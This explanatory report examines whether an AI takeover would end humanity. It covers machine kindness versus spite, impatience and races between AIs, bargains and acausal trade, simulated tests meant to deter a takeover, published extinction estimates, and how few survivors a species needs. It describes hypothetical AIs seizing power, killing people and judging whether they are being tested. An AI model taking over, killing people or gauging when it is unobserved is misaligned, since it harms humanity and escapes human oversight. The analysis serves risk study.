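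Acting on slight spite would take a machine as few resources as acting on slight kindness. A reader of the same essay asks why a machine that picks up one part in a trillion of human sympathy would not also pick up one part in a trillion of the human pleasure in seeing enemies suffer. Christiano accepts that a machine might care about people in ways that conflict with what they want, and maintains only that it is unlikely not to care at all. Training gives some reason to expect more kindness than spite, since companies reward helpfulness and try to train cruelty out. But a slight lean toward kindness is weak reassurance when such small amounts of either would decide what happens to people.

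### A small concern and a small share

A machine that cares slightly about people will not necessarily give them a small share of its resources. Suppose one machine will spend up to a billionth of whatever it owns on keeping people alive, while another puts a fixed value on human survival, equal to a thousand stars. While each owns a single solar system, the second looks far kinder, because it would give up everything it owned to keep people alive. But if saving them meant a month's delay that would lose the machine 25 billion stars, the second would let them die, while the first would still save them.

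Critics of Greenblatt think that a trained machine is more likely to resemble the second one. A billionth of the universe is many galaxies, and the machine has other uses for them. Even a month's delay loses it about three stars for each of the eight billion people alive. On this view, a weak preference affects what a machine does only if the machine has some special feature, such as a taste for variety or a declining interest in extra galaxies.

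Greenblatt replies that by slight concern he means the first machine's kind, a willingness to give up a little whenever a decision calls for it. He points out that even fairly utilitarian people, who judge acts by their total results, probably wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy. That seems true, but probably more because they have a scruple against killing than because they have added up the value of the victims. Greenblatt concedes that a machine interested only in the final arrangement of matter would have no such scruple. People therefore need the machine to have something like a rule against killing them, which it could lack even if it were quite fond of them.

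### When cheapness is not enough

Greenblatt lists three conditions under which even the right kind of slight concern would fail. One is that the machine is impatient. His rough threshold is a machine that would lose more than a millionth of the value at stake if it were delayed by a month. A machine that discounted the future by just over a thousandth of one per cent a year would cross that threshold. At 10 per cent a year, a rate that many businesses would find normal, a month's delay would lose about 0.8 per cent of the value at stake, nearly 500 million times as much as the lost galaxies. Greenblatt takes partial comfort in the fact that an impatient machine has less reason to seize power in the first place, because much of the prize arrives late, and more reason to accept a deal from people.

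Christiano thought the danger most likely to kill people after a takeover was a race between several machines. Suppose two machines would each like to spare humanity, but doing so requires a month's pause. A machine that pauses alone loses a tenth of its future territory to the other, while if both pause, each loses only one part in 60 billion. Neither will pause alone, so people live only if the machines can agree to pause and check that both do.

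Neglect is the third danger. People and organisations are bad at acting on goals they care about only slightly, even when those goals need very few resources, because organising the action takes more effort than the goal is worth to them. Many people would pay a penny to save a particular beetle, but almost nobody arranges to do it. Greenblatt thinks a machine might do better because it would already be managing an enormous industrial project, and he calls this kind of neglect plausible but unlikely.

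### What people could offer

People might try to bargain for their own survival, for example by helping a machine gain power in return for a promise to spare them. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, another part of the book's supplement, gives two reasons not to trust such a promise: a machine is unlikely to have anything like a human sense of honour, and once it is a superintelligence, nobody can punish it for breaking its word.

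A bargain could last even if the machine placed no value on keeping its word, as long as people kept producing something it wanted. A ruler who lives on taxes benefits from leaving taxpayers alive, and a patient one takes less this year so that there will be more to take later. Even a machine that cared only about making paperclips might treat people this way.

The economic law of comparative advantage seems to support the idea that a bargain could keep people alive. Under this law, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, two imaginary countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours of labour and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

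But the calculation assumes that the Sylvanians survive. It doesn't show that Freedonia gains more by trading with them than by taking their land. The tax argument has the same weakness, and neither argument shows that people would be safe from a machine that can replace them as farmers replaced horses.

### Payment from aliens

Someone who values human lives more than the machine does might offer it something in exchange for them. Greenblatt puts somewhat more hope in such a trade than in the machine's own kindness. The most straightforward trading partners would be aliens. An expanding machine civilisation may eventually meet an alien one, and some of the aliens might offer energy, matter or whatever else the machine wanted to get humanity back. A machine that foresaw this could keep people to trade later.

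Soares finds part of this plausible. In his replies to readers of *But why would the AI kill us?*, he agrees that a machine might save records of human brains and sell them to aliens. He leaves this possibility out of his warnings because people who ask whether AI would kill them aren't usually asking whether they might end up in a zoo run by aliens. He thinks most people would call it death if a machine destroyed their body and somebody ran a copy of their mind much later.

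The buyers would have to be kind in an unusually specific way, minding that these particular beings are gone. If they simply liked happy creatures, they could make as many as they wished at home. If Matolcsi is right that the nearest expanding civilisation is probably at least 100 million light years away, the machine would also have to keep what it was selling for tens of millions of years before the first sale. Frozen records would be much easier to keep for that long than a living population. Aliens who insisted on an unbroken line of living people could give the machine a reason to keep humans alive, but such aliens would be rarer still.

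### Payment from other worlds

Some writers hope that a hostile machine would spare people as part of a trade with humans it can never meet. In acausal trade, agents who cannot communicate cooperate by each acting on a prediction of what the other would do in return. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, history constantly branches into parallel worlds, and in some of them people may build a superintelligence that does what they want. Those people could use part of their universe to make paperclips, or whatever else a hostile machine in another branch would like, if that machine spares the people in its own branch. They would use their superintelligence to predict what the machine would do, and the machine would predict that they would keep their side of the deal.

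Both sides can gain because they value extra resources differently. People who already own billions of galaxies may care little about one more but a great deal about whether other humans survive. The machine gives up a month of expansion and gets more paperclips in total, provided it cares about paperclips in worlds it will never see.

The price depends on how often people succeed. Let *s* be the share of worlds in which they keep control, and let *T* be the fraction of their resources that they pay. A machine that counts paperclips in every world equally gains from the deal if

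*sT* > (1 − *s*)*c*

where *c* is again the cost of sparing people. If people succeed in 1 per cent of worlds and sparing them costs one part in 60 billion, the successful need to pay only about one part in 600 million. That would be a bargain for anyone who cared about the others at all.

Soares's main objection, which Matolcsi quotes, is that *s* could be far smaller than humanity's estimated chance of success. Somebody who gives humanity a 20 per cent chance may just not know which way an almost settled outcome will go, and needn't believe that people succeed in 20 per cent of the branches. If success would now take 75 lucky coin tosses in a row, it happens in one branch out of about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup>. The reachable universe has only about 10<sup>21</sup> stars by the figures above, so the survivors could not secure even one star for people in each of the other branches if they gave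 up every star they had.

Matolcsi answers that a machine could consider worlds that split from ours 200 years ago, or civilisations that merely resemble ours, whose fates might vary much more than those of branches that split today. This helps, but the more a civilisation differs from ours, the less reason there is to expect it to care about us in particular.

Soares also doubts that the successful would know what to offer, since one machine might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi thinks this objection is mistaken, and he is right about the arithmetic. If there are a thousand equally common kinds of machine, each kind controls a thousandth of the lost worlds and gives up a thousandth as much as one kind controlling them all would, so the successful can split the same total a thousand ways. They still need a roughly correct list of what the machines want, because anything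 they spend on a goal that no machine has is wasted.

They might also prefer to spend the resources on themselves. Matolcsi replies that a few people could provide the resources from their own share without all of humanity agreeing, and he promises to do so himself if he ever gets the chance.

In a 2022 essay on decision theory, Soares stresses that the payment has to depend on what the machine does. If people would pay anyway, the machine can take the payment and kill everyone. If they can't tell a machine that will keep the deal from one that will break it, keeping the deal earns the machine nothing. This is a strong objection to people today making a deal with a machine they barely understand. It is weaker against a deal made by descendants with a superintelligence to help them, although they would still be predicting a mind they had never met.

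### The fear of being tested

Matolcsi prefers to describe the bargain without parallel worlds. In this version, people somewhere succeed and conquer a large part of the universe. They run many simulations of civilisations about to build superintelligence, convincing enough to fool an AI that has only just become able to take over. When an AI seizes power in a simulation, they watch what it does. To pass, it must stop other dangerous AIs, leave people free on Earth for at least a billion years, and alter its own code so that it can never go back on this. It must do so before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is real. If it passes, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it fails, they give it at most a computer to run on.

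A hostile machine in the real world can't be sure that it isn't in one of these tests. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to being in one. If it spares people, it gains ten planets in a simulation but loses one planet in the real world, so it should spare them when 10*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* is above about 9 per cent. Matolcsi admits that the machine could lose far more than a planet through delay, and says that the simulators would then have to raise the reward to match.

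The simulators can raise *p* by running more simulations. If people succeed in 1 per cent of worlds and run a thousand simulations in each, there are about ten simulated takeovers for every real one, and *p* is about 91 per cent. But this doesn't get round the coin tosses. A machine that always wants more resources values the total reward, so a thousand simulations that each offer a thousandth of the reward are worth no more to it than one that offers all of it. The number of simulations therefore cancels out, and the inequality stays the same.

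The number does matter for a machine with a limited goal, such as its own survival. The simulators need very few resources to let a thousand such machines live, and the extra galaxies in the real world are worth almost nothing to any of them. Matolcsi thinks people could ask such a machine for much more than their lives, perhaps even control of the future.

Soares expects a superintelligence to recognise the real world, partly because reality contains vastly more computing power than any simulation inside it. This seems right about simulations that people could run today. But Matolcsi relies on simulators who command many galaxies, could use real planets as stage sets, and could tamper with the machine's senses and even its reasoning. The rule about committing early exists because the machine would become more confident that its world was real as it spread through space.

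It is harder to explain why the simulators would reward mercy in particular. Soares notes that they might just as well reward a machine for pursuing its own goals effectively, or for filling the universe with corkscrews. Matolcsi answers that anyone who bothers to simulate the Earth at this moment in its history probably has some connection with it, and that humanity's descendants are the obvious candidates. But rival machines might also have reasons to study this moment, and he accepts that if there are enough kinds of possible simulator, the machine might give up guessing and do as it likes. It might also refuse, as many shrewd people would, to trade a tangible planet for a reward from beings it has never seen.

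A machine that accepted the whole argument might still kill many people while taking power. Under Matolcsi's scheme, it would lose part of its reward for each death, but if the world is real, a slightly better chance of winning the universe is worth far more than that. He thinks the machine would have no reason to drop nuclear weapons on Papua New Guinea, but that the bargain would not stop it from dropping them on the United States if that helped it win.

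## How likely is extinction if machines take over?

A few writers have tried to put a number on the chance that a takeover would end the species. Their answers run from about one in four to near certainty. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but some of it comes from comparing figures that measure different things. Three quantities are easy to confuse:

- The chance of takeover is the probability that one happens within some period.
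- The chance of extinction given takeover supposes that one has happened, and is the probability that nobody is left alive.
- The expected share of deaths given takeover is the average proportion of people who die, taken over all the ways a takeover might go.

Suppose 40 of every 100 possible takeovers would kill 95 per cent of people and the other 60 would kill nobody. The expected share of deaths is then 38 per cent, but the chance of extinction is zero.

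Anyone who wants the overall chance that a takeover wipes out humanity has to multiply:

*P*(takeover and extinction) = *P*(takeover) × *P*(extinction given takeover)

In 2023 Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent, and the chance that most people would die because of one at 11 per cent. He therefore thought that a takeover, if it happened, had an even chance of killing most people. The 11 per cent figure alone could easily mislead readers into thinking he expected takeovers to be fairly harmless.

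### Greenblatt's calculation

The fullest published calculation is in Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research. He doesn't count it as a takeover if the AIs gain power through deals with people that they largely honour. He defines extinction as the takeover causing the death of every human within 300 years. He doesn't count people who agree to become uploads as dead, but he does count people whose minds the AIs rewrite beyond recognition without their consent.

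He begins with industrial expansion, the very fast growth of machine-run mining, energy use and manufacturing. He gives an 85 per cent chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, whether from their own concern or from trade. He then allows a 20 per cent chance that this motive is not enough, because the AIs are impatient, at odds with one another or neglectful. The chance that the motive exists and is enough is

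0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

Greenblatt also sees a 30 per cent chance that the AIs care much more than slightly, which would overcome most of those obstacles. He therefore cuts the 20 per cent to 15, which raises the product to 72 per cent. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly at all, so he settles on about 75 per cent. That leaves a 25 per cent chance that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone. He doesn't derive that last figure, but it equals the chance that the AIs have no motive to spare people, in which case he thinks expansion would kill everyone.

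The AIs might also want to kill people, or to do something to them that amounts to killing. People appear so often in training data that an AI's goals could involve them in some harmful way. Greenblatt puts the chance of this causing many deaths at 8 per cent, and of it causing extinction at 4 per cent.

Finally, killing people might help the AIs to win power or keep it, and failed takeover attempts could also kill many. If expansion doesn't kill everyone, Greenblatt expects the struggle for power to kill 25 per cent of people on average, with a 5 per cent chance of extinction.

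| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| Active wish to kill or alter people | 4% |
| The takeover itself | 5% |
| Total | 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25% |

Adding the three probabilities slightly overstates the risk of extinction, because it double-counts cases where more than one cause would have killed everyone. Multiplying the chances of escaping each cause, then subtracting the result from one, gives 22 per cent instead. The difference is trivial when the inputs are this rough.

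In the 75 per cent of cases where somebody survives, Greenblatt estimates that about 35 per cent of people die. The expected share of deaths is therefore

0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%

or about half of everyone alive. He doesn't show how he reaches 35 per cent, but his other figures lead there. Where expansion leaves survivors, it still kills about 16 per cent of people on average, and where the takeover leaves survivors it kills about 21 per cent. Together they kill 34 per cent, and active malice accounts for the small remainder.

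### The same calculation with one number changed

A sceptical reader of Greenblatt's notes accepts how the argument works but puts the chance that the AIs would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. The reader allows 1 per cent for concern picked up in training, 1 per cent for acausal trade with humans in other branches of history, and 5 to 10 per cent for trade of any kind with aliens. The figure for training is so low because the reader thinks concern for real people would survive in a superintelligence only if its makers had aligned it very well, in which case there would have been no takeover.

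The table uses the sceptic's figure in Greenblatt's calculation and changes only one of his other inputs. The chance of strong concern cannot be 30 per cent if the chance of any concern is 15 per cent, so the chance that a slight motive is not enough returns to 20 per cent.

| | Greenblatt | Sceptic at 15% | Sceptic at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs have some motive to spare people | 85% | 15% | 10% |
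| The motive exists and is enough | 72% | 12% | 8% |
| Expansion kills everyone | 15% | 85% | 90% |
| Extinction from any cause | 25% | 86% | 91% |
| Expected share of people who die | 50% | 91% | 94% |

These results assume that AIs with no motive to spare people always expand far enough to kill everyone. If expansion killed everyone in only three-fifths of the bad cases, which is the ratio of Greenblatt's 15 per cent to his 25 per cent, the sceptic's chance of extinction would be just under 60 per cent. Either way, changing one input that nobody has measured at least doubles the chance of extinction.

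Greenblatt has since become somewhat more pessimistic. In the discussion below his notes, he gives a 35 per cent chance that the AIs care enough for their own reasons. He gives a 75 per cent chance that trade provides the motive, provided the AIs take acausal trade seriously and nobody outbids the people who want humanity saved. If the two motives were independent and these conditions held, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.65 × 0.25, or 84 per cent, which is very close to his original figure. But he agrees that they are correlated, since both depend on how readily powerful minds come to care about weak ones. If trade would also have motivated every AI that cared, the chance would be only 75 per cent. He now gives about a 25 per cent chance that expansion causes something close to extinction, which would raise his total to roughly a third.

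### Where the rival estimates differ

In his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano gives his best-known figure, about a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would cause billions of deaths. That is twice Greenblatt's estimate for extinction, but the two figures measure different things, since billions of deaths could leave billions alive. The two men are close to agreement. Both think the machines will probably care a little about humans, and both expect most of the killing to come from situations in which caring a little is not enough to prevent it.

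Another commenter on Greenblatt's notes expects 89 per cent of people to die if AIs take over, and thinks a takeover would kill either almost nobody or almost everybody. The commenter argues that people would fight if they saw the oceans starting to boil, and the AIs would then either lose or kill them all. Hospitals, armies and power grids would also hold deaths down until they failed, and then deaths would soar. The commenter compares this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

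The commenter's overall forecast, which does not suppose a takeover, has three parts. There is a 29 per cent chance that everyone dies or that only a tiny remnant lives on in captivity, an 8 per cent chance of a death toll between 1 and 99 per cent, and a 63 per cent chance of a lower toll. The 89 per cent follows if takeovers make up exactly the first two groups, and if half of all people die on average in the second:

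(29 + 4) / 37 ≈ 89%

The figure seems to depend on assuming that AIs never take over without killing at least one person in a hundred. If bloodless takeovers added another 10 percentage points to the forecast, the expected share of deaths would fall to 70 per cent. The airliner comparison is also weaker than it looks, because everyone on an aircraft hits the ground at the same speed, whereas people are spread across the planet and some are much harder to reach than others.

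Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain that everyone would die. According to *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a critical essay on their book, they find this about as obvious as a person losing at chess to Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. They are this confident because they believe that getting a superintelligence to care even a tiny bit about people is almost as hard as aligning it completely. Greenblatt thinks ordinary commercial training could easily produce that much concern without anyone solving complete alignment.

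Part of the gap comes from what each side counts as death. In his replies to Christiano, Soares says it is moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans. But he expects such an AI to build an improved imitation of humanity, and he counts that as killing us. He also says he is not arguing with high confidence that people would have no future at all. Replying to a similar point, Greenblatt says that counting uploads made without consent as deaths would barely change his estimates, because a machine that bothered to save people would probably do it in a way they wanted.

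Several of Greenblatt's readers think his weakest estimate is the 5 per cent chance of extinction during the takeover itself. An AI only a little cleverer than humanity would face threats from missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, and a manufactured plague would remove all three once robots could keep the power stations running. Greenblatt points out that human coups usually kill few people. His critics answer that a general who seizes a country wants subjects to rule and fears sanctions, while an AI needs neither subjects nor trading partners. That seems right, so coups are a poor guide. Greenblatt's better argument is that an AI gathering power gradually would gain little from mass killing early on, when it would provoke a response, or at the end, when it had already won. He also doubts that starting a nuclear war would kill even a quarter of humanity.

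An AI's slight concern for humans, like the bargains, would offer little protection while the AI was still fighting for power. If the 5 per cent figure were 50 per cent, Greenblatt's estimate of the chance of extinction would be about 59 per cent, even with his optimistic view of the machines' motives.

### The warnings of 2026

The most widely reported figures of 2026 are for the overall chance that AI causes extinction, not the chance of extinction once a takeover has happened. In September, after a colleague resigned in protest from the AI company Anthropic, the company's alignment lead, Evan Hubinger, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger also considered the current risk low.

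Hubinger's estimate combines the chance of a takeover with the chance that it would cause extinction, without separating them. It implies that a takeover within ten years is a little over 10 per cent likely if every takeover ends in extinction, but more than 40 per cent likely if only a quarter do. Greenblatt and Yudkowsky could both accept his figure and still disagree completely about whether people could survive under machine rule.

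Christiano's warnings in November were mainly about takeover. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports a lecture in Toronto in which he said there was a high risk of a takeover within three years, and "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. In an interview published six days later, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year at closer to 10 per cent than to 1. He spoke as a private citizen, although he had recently joined the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI. He was much less specific about deaths, saying only that it was "reasonably likely" that many people would die during the takeover or soon afterwards.

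He did tell his audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. Wells's subtitle restated this as the stronger claim that AI will probably kill most of us. If a takeover has a 50% chance of happening and would kill half of humanity, each person has a 25% chance of dying in it. That could be higher than their chance of dying from any other single cause, even though they would still have a 75% chance of dying from something else.

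Surveys give much lower numbers, but they ask a different question. Between May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at prediction) about a catastrophe in which AI causes more than a tenth of humanity to die within five years. The median expert gave this a 2 per cent chance by 2100 if AI progressed slowly up to 2030. If AI progressed fast enough to match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work, the median expert's estimates were 1 per cent by 2030 and 10 per cent by 2100.

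This survey would count an AI-designed plague that killed a billion people as a catastrophe even if no takeover occurred, but would not count a takeover that killed nobody. Its low figures are therefore little help in estimating how deadly a takeover would be. An expert who answered 10 per cent might think takeover very unlikely but always fatal, or quite likely but usually survivable. The survey also closed before AI systems produced the hundreds of mathematical results that Christiano gives as one reason for his alarm, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

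An earlier tournament, held in 2022, did cover extinction. Rose Hadshar and the same institute report that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts gave forecasts on threats to humanity. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median expert put it at 3 per cent. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, humanity counted as extinct if its population fell below 5,000. The two groups argued for months, with prizes for accuracy and for persuading others, but barely changed their forecasts.

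### Ball's objection

The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, thinks that arguing over these numbers already concedes too much to the AI industry, which he blames for setting the terms of the debate. Lowering Hubinger's estimate from 10 per cent to 2 would not answer that objection. He says companies have drawn on a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines and cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. Journalists then assume that the people who build AI must know best what it will do, so a young researcher's resignation can start a panic.

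He is right that training language models gives an engineer no special knowledge of what a superintelligence would do with the Sun, let alone what aliens might trade for human beings. Most of the inputs in Greenblatt's calculation concern questions like these, and putting percentages on them can make a story look like a measurement.

But the origin of an idea doesn't settle whether it is true. Some people who hold this one have no product to sell, and Ball himself notes that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak more freely about the dangers. Ball's objection also bears mainly on whether a takeover will happen. Someone who thinks a takeover is a fantasy can still ask what would follow from one, just as a historian can ask what would have happened if Napoleon had won at Waterloo. Ball could fairly reply that historians seldom answer such questions with percentages.

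### How much the numbers are worth

No machine has ever taken over a planet, so there is no base rate for how often such takeovers end in human extinction. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, tried to build a substitute from other kinds of event that a takeover might resemble, and found that AIs gaining control was much more likely than human extinction. He describes the exercise as rough and full of subjective judgements. The result depends on which events are included in the comparison, and people who disagree about AI will also disagree about which ones belong there.

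The inputs also depend on one another. Greenblatt treats the AIs' motives and the violence of the takeover as independent, but an AI that cared about people would probably also try to seize power with fewer deaths. And if the sceptic is right, a takeover is evidence that the AIs' makers failed badly, which should lower every hopeful estimate. One mistaken belief about how minds come to care will push several inputs in the same direction, so the errors won't cancel out.

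Very few people have produced these figures, and many of them know one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's later study of why people disagree about AI risk, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, had 22 participants, half of them worried and half sceptical. In February 2026, 59 people at a private summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 per cent. The organisers had invited people who already worked on such risks, so the median reflects that selection.

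One person's estimates can also vary widely. A commenter on Soares's essay gave a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people, then later cut it to 20. Christiano warned in 2023 that he might say 33 per cent one day and 66 the next, and that readers should treat his figures as having half a significant digit.

Such an estimate can still be useful if its reasoning is shown. Greenblatt's 25 per cent is a weak prediction, but his calculation shows that people who accept nearly all of his reasoning can reach 90 per cent by doubting one premise. The calculation also makes near certainty of extinction hard to defend, because that requires almost complete confidence that no machine would have even a slight motive to spare anyone, or that the motive would nearly always fail. Very low figures for extinction given takeover are no easier to defend, because they require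 both a reliable motive to spare people and a takeover in which killing them brings no advantage.

Greenblatt and Christiano say the exact figure should hardly affect what anyone does, because a 10 per cent chance of billions of deaths is already intolerable. A participant in the discussion of Soares's essay replies that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who will own the galaxies. The participant argues that telling people without good grounds that they will almost certainly die would mislead them about what they most want to know, and compares it to a climate campaigner claiming that one missed emissions target will kill everybody.

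## How few survivors could carry on the species?

Many forecasters doubt that a machine could or would kill everyone. Teams in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament summarised the arguments behind their forecasts, and Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute published extracts. One team wrote that perhaps the most common argument against extinction was that "killing all but 5,000 humans is incredibly difficult". Another pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara, and that uncontacted tribes, with perhaps ten thousand members, need nothing from the rest of civilisation. A third argued that a machine would have no reason to exterminate remote villagers, who would pose no more threat to it than raccoons.

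A disaster that killed 999,999 of every million people would still leave 8,000 alive. But *Extinction of the human species* argues that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe need only kill virtually everyone and leave the rest unable to carry on. If those 8,000 people were spread evenly over the world's land, each would have an area nearly the size of Wales, and most would never meet anyone else.

### What a small population needs

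Small groups face dangers that barely affect large ones. *Pragmatic population viability targets in a rapidly changing world* (Traill, Brook and colleagues, 2010) lists several. Births and deaths vary by chance, and if a band has only five children, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all are the same sex. One bad season can hit everybody at once, and there may be too few people to help each other through it. Relatives also have children together, and the group loses gene variants that it might later need against a new disease.

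Inbreeding does harm because everyone carries some faulty gene variants that have little effect as long as the second copy of the gene works. Related parents may both pass the same faulty variant to their child. Geneticists measure the risk with the inbreeding coefficient *F*, the probability that both of a person's copies of a gene descend from a single copy in a shared ancestor. *F* is 6.25 per cent for the child of first cousins and 25 per cent for the child of a brother and sister.

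How fast *F* rises depends on the effective population size, *N*<sub>e</sub>, which is the size of an idealised population that would become inbred, or lose genetic variety, at the same rate as the real one. An idealised population stays the same size, its members pair at random, and all have the same chance of leaving children. A real group's effective size is usually well below its headcount. For example, a group of 50 women and 5 men has an effective size of only about 18, according to a formula in Allendorf, Hössjer and Ryman (2024), *What does effective population size tell us about loss of allelic variation?*

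A population of effective size *N*<sub>e</sub> has 2*N*<sub>e</sub> copies of each gene, so two copies picked at random have a 1 in 2*N*<sub>e</sub> chance of coming from the same copy one generation earlier. After *t* generations, starting from unrelated founders,

*F* = 1 − (1 − 1/(2*N*<sub>e</sub>))<sup>*t*</sup>

After twenty generations, or about 500 years, a population with an effective size of 50 would have an inbreeding coefficient, *F*, of 1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or 18 per cent. That is about midway between the values for a child of half-siblings and a child of full siblings. With an effective size of 500, *F* would be 1 − 0.999<sup>20</sup>, or 2 per cent, slightly more than for a child of second cousins.

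Rare variants disappear faster than this suggests. If a variant makes up 1 per cent of the copies of a gene, an idealised population of 50 has a 37 per cent chance of losing it in one generation, while one of 500 has about a 1 in 23,000 chance. Allendorf and his co-authors warn that this loss matters most for genes with many variants, which often include genes that help animals resist disease.

### Ninety-eight people or forty thousand

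Estimates of the smallest viable population range from under a hundred to tens of thousands. The best known is the 50/500 rule, which Franklin proposed for conservation in 1980. Traill and his co-authors reviewed the decades of research that followed. In *Computing the minimal crew* (2018), Marin and Beluffi simulated human crews on a voyage to the nearest star and compared their estimate with those of the anthropologists John Moore and Cameron Smith.

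| Estimate | Size | What it should secure | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/500 rule, lower figure | *N*<sub>e</sub> of 50 | About five generations without serious inbreeding | Genetic theory |
| 50/500 rule, upper figure | *N*<sub>e</sub> of 500 | Enough variety to keep evolving | Genetic theory |
| Traill and colleagues | At least 5,000 adults | Long-term survival in the wild | Review of theory, simulations and field counts |
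| Moore | 150–180 people | A voyage of 200 years | Simulation |
| Marin and Beluffi | 98 people | A voyage of 6,300 years | Simulation |
| Smith | 14,000–44,000 people | A voyage that preserves great genetic diversity | Calculation from population statistics |

Some of the disagreement comes from converting effective sizes into headcounts. At an effective size of about 500, new mutations replace genetic variety as fast as chance removes it. Traill and colleagues convert this to 5,000 adults by assuming that a wild population's effective size is about a tenth of its adults. The more recent averages cited by Allendorf and colleagues are closer to a third, which would reduce the requirement to about 1,400. However, *Estimating the Effective Population Size Across Space and Time*, a study of chimpanzees, reports that some geneticists now want to double the rule's thresholds from 50 and 500 to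 100 and 1,000.

The estimate depends just as much on the chance of survival required. Most of the animal estimates come from computer models that simulate a population many times with random births, droughts and epidemics. By convention, researchers look for the smallest population with a 90 per cent chance of lasting 100 years. Requiring 90 per cent instead of 50 can raise the estimate by up to 10,000 animals, and published estimates for single species range from 20 to 100,000. People can store grain, treat wounds and arrange marriages between villages, so the animal figures are probably too high for a well-organised human group, though perhaps not for city dwellers who have never grown food.

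Marin and Beluffi's much lower figure assumes a very well-organised group. The founders are unrelated and about 20 years old, half of them are women, and they live on a ship that holds 500. Women have children between the ages of 32 and 40, three each on average, until the ship is 90 per cent full, and then births stop until somebody dies. A disaster kills 30 per cent of the crew in year 2500 of the voyage. The program forbids inbreeding, so a crew can die out because nobody has a permitted partner. About half of the simulated voyages with 50 founders succeeded, and all of those with 98 did.

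The ban on inbreeding can't have been complete. By the seventh generation, each person's family tree has 128 places for founders but only 98 founders to fill them, so some ancestors must have been related to their partners. The program presumably excluded only closer relatives. It also left out mutation, natural selection and the random loss of gene variants, and Marin and Beluffi call 98 a lower limit. Smith's estimate is much larger partly because he wanted to preserve genetic diversity, which their program doesn't account for.

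Their most useful result is that a crew of 98 who could adjust their birth rate did better than a crew of 14,000 whose average was fixed at two children per woman, following Moore's recommendations. The larger crew died out after about 1,300 years, because two children per woman are not quite enough to replace a population in which some people are infertile or die young.

Growth also limits inbreeding. Suppose 100 survivors double their numbers every generation, and assume for simplicity that the effective size equals the headcount. After seven generations there are 12,800 people, and *F* has risen by only about 1 per cent, mostly in the first two generations. If the population stayed at 100, *F* would keep rising by half a per cent every generation. The northern elephant seal recovered after hunters had almost wiped it out, and the best-fitting model in *Genomic and fitness consequences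 of a near-extinction event* suggests that its population was tiny for only six generations. A very small group can therefore refound a species if it has room to grow, but is in much more danger if something keeps it small.

### Did human ancestors nearly die out?

One genetic study seemed to show that human ancestors survived for about 117,000 years with only about 1,280 breeding individuals. Hu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*, inferred this from the genomes of 3,154 living people and dated the period to between 930,000 and 813,000 years ago. Over those nearly 4,900 generations of 24 years, the formula above implies that the population would have lost 85 per cent of its original genetic variety, though mutation would have replaced some of it.

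Hu's team counted how many gene variants were rare in their sample and how many were common, then used the program FitCoal to find the population history that best explained the counts. But different histories can produce almost identical counts. Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, simulated genomes from a history with only a mild decline. Two other methods recovered roughly the right history, but FitCoal's result showed a severe crash that was not in the simulation. They also found it suspicious that Hu's team had detected the crash in African populations but not in others. The ancestors of the two groups separated less than 100,000 years ago, so a crash 900,000 years ago should show up in both.

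In *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans*, Cousins and Durvasula (2025) found that a model with the population crash fits the data worse than one without it. Chris Stringer argued in the Natural History Museum's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash* that a worldwide collapse caused by the climate should have left a wider gap in the fossil record.

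The original team has defended its result in *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports that FitCoal finds a crash in simulated data that contains one, while mushi, the program Deng's team used to construct its milder history, misses it. The original team also now finds no significant difference between African and other populations, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026). These findings weaken two of the criticisms. But a method that detects real crashes may also report false ones, which was Deng's main complaint.

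Even if the crash was real, it is weak evidence of how likely a population that small is to survive. It would show that one population of about 1,280 breeding individuals lasted for a very long time, but any populations of that size that died out left no descendants whose genomes anyone could study.

### Survivors under a lasting ruler

In *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?*, the educational site AISafety.info replies to the tournament's forecasters that planetary machine rule differs from a plague or a nuclear war because it doesn't end. An explosion has a blast radius and antibodies can stop a pandemic, but neither limit would apply to a machine industry that kept growing.

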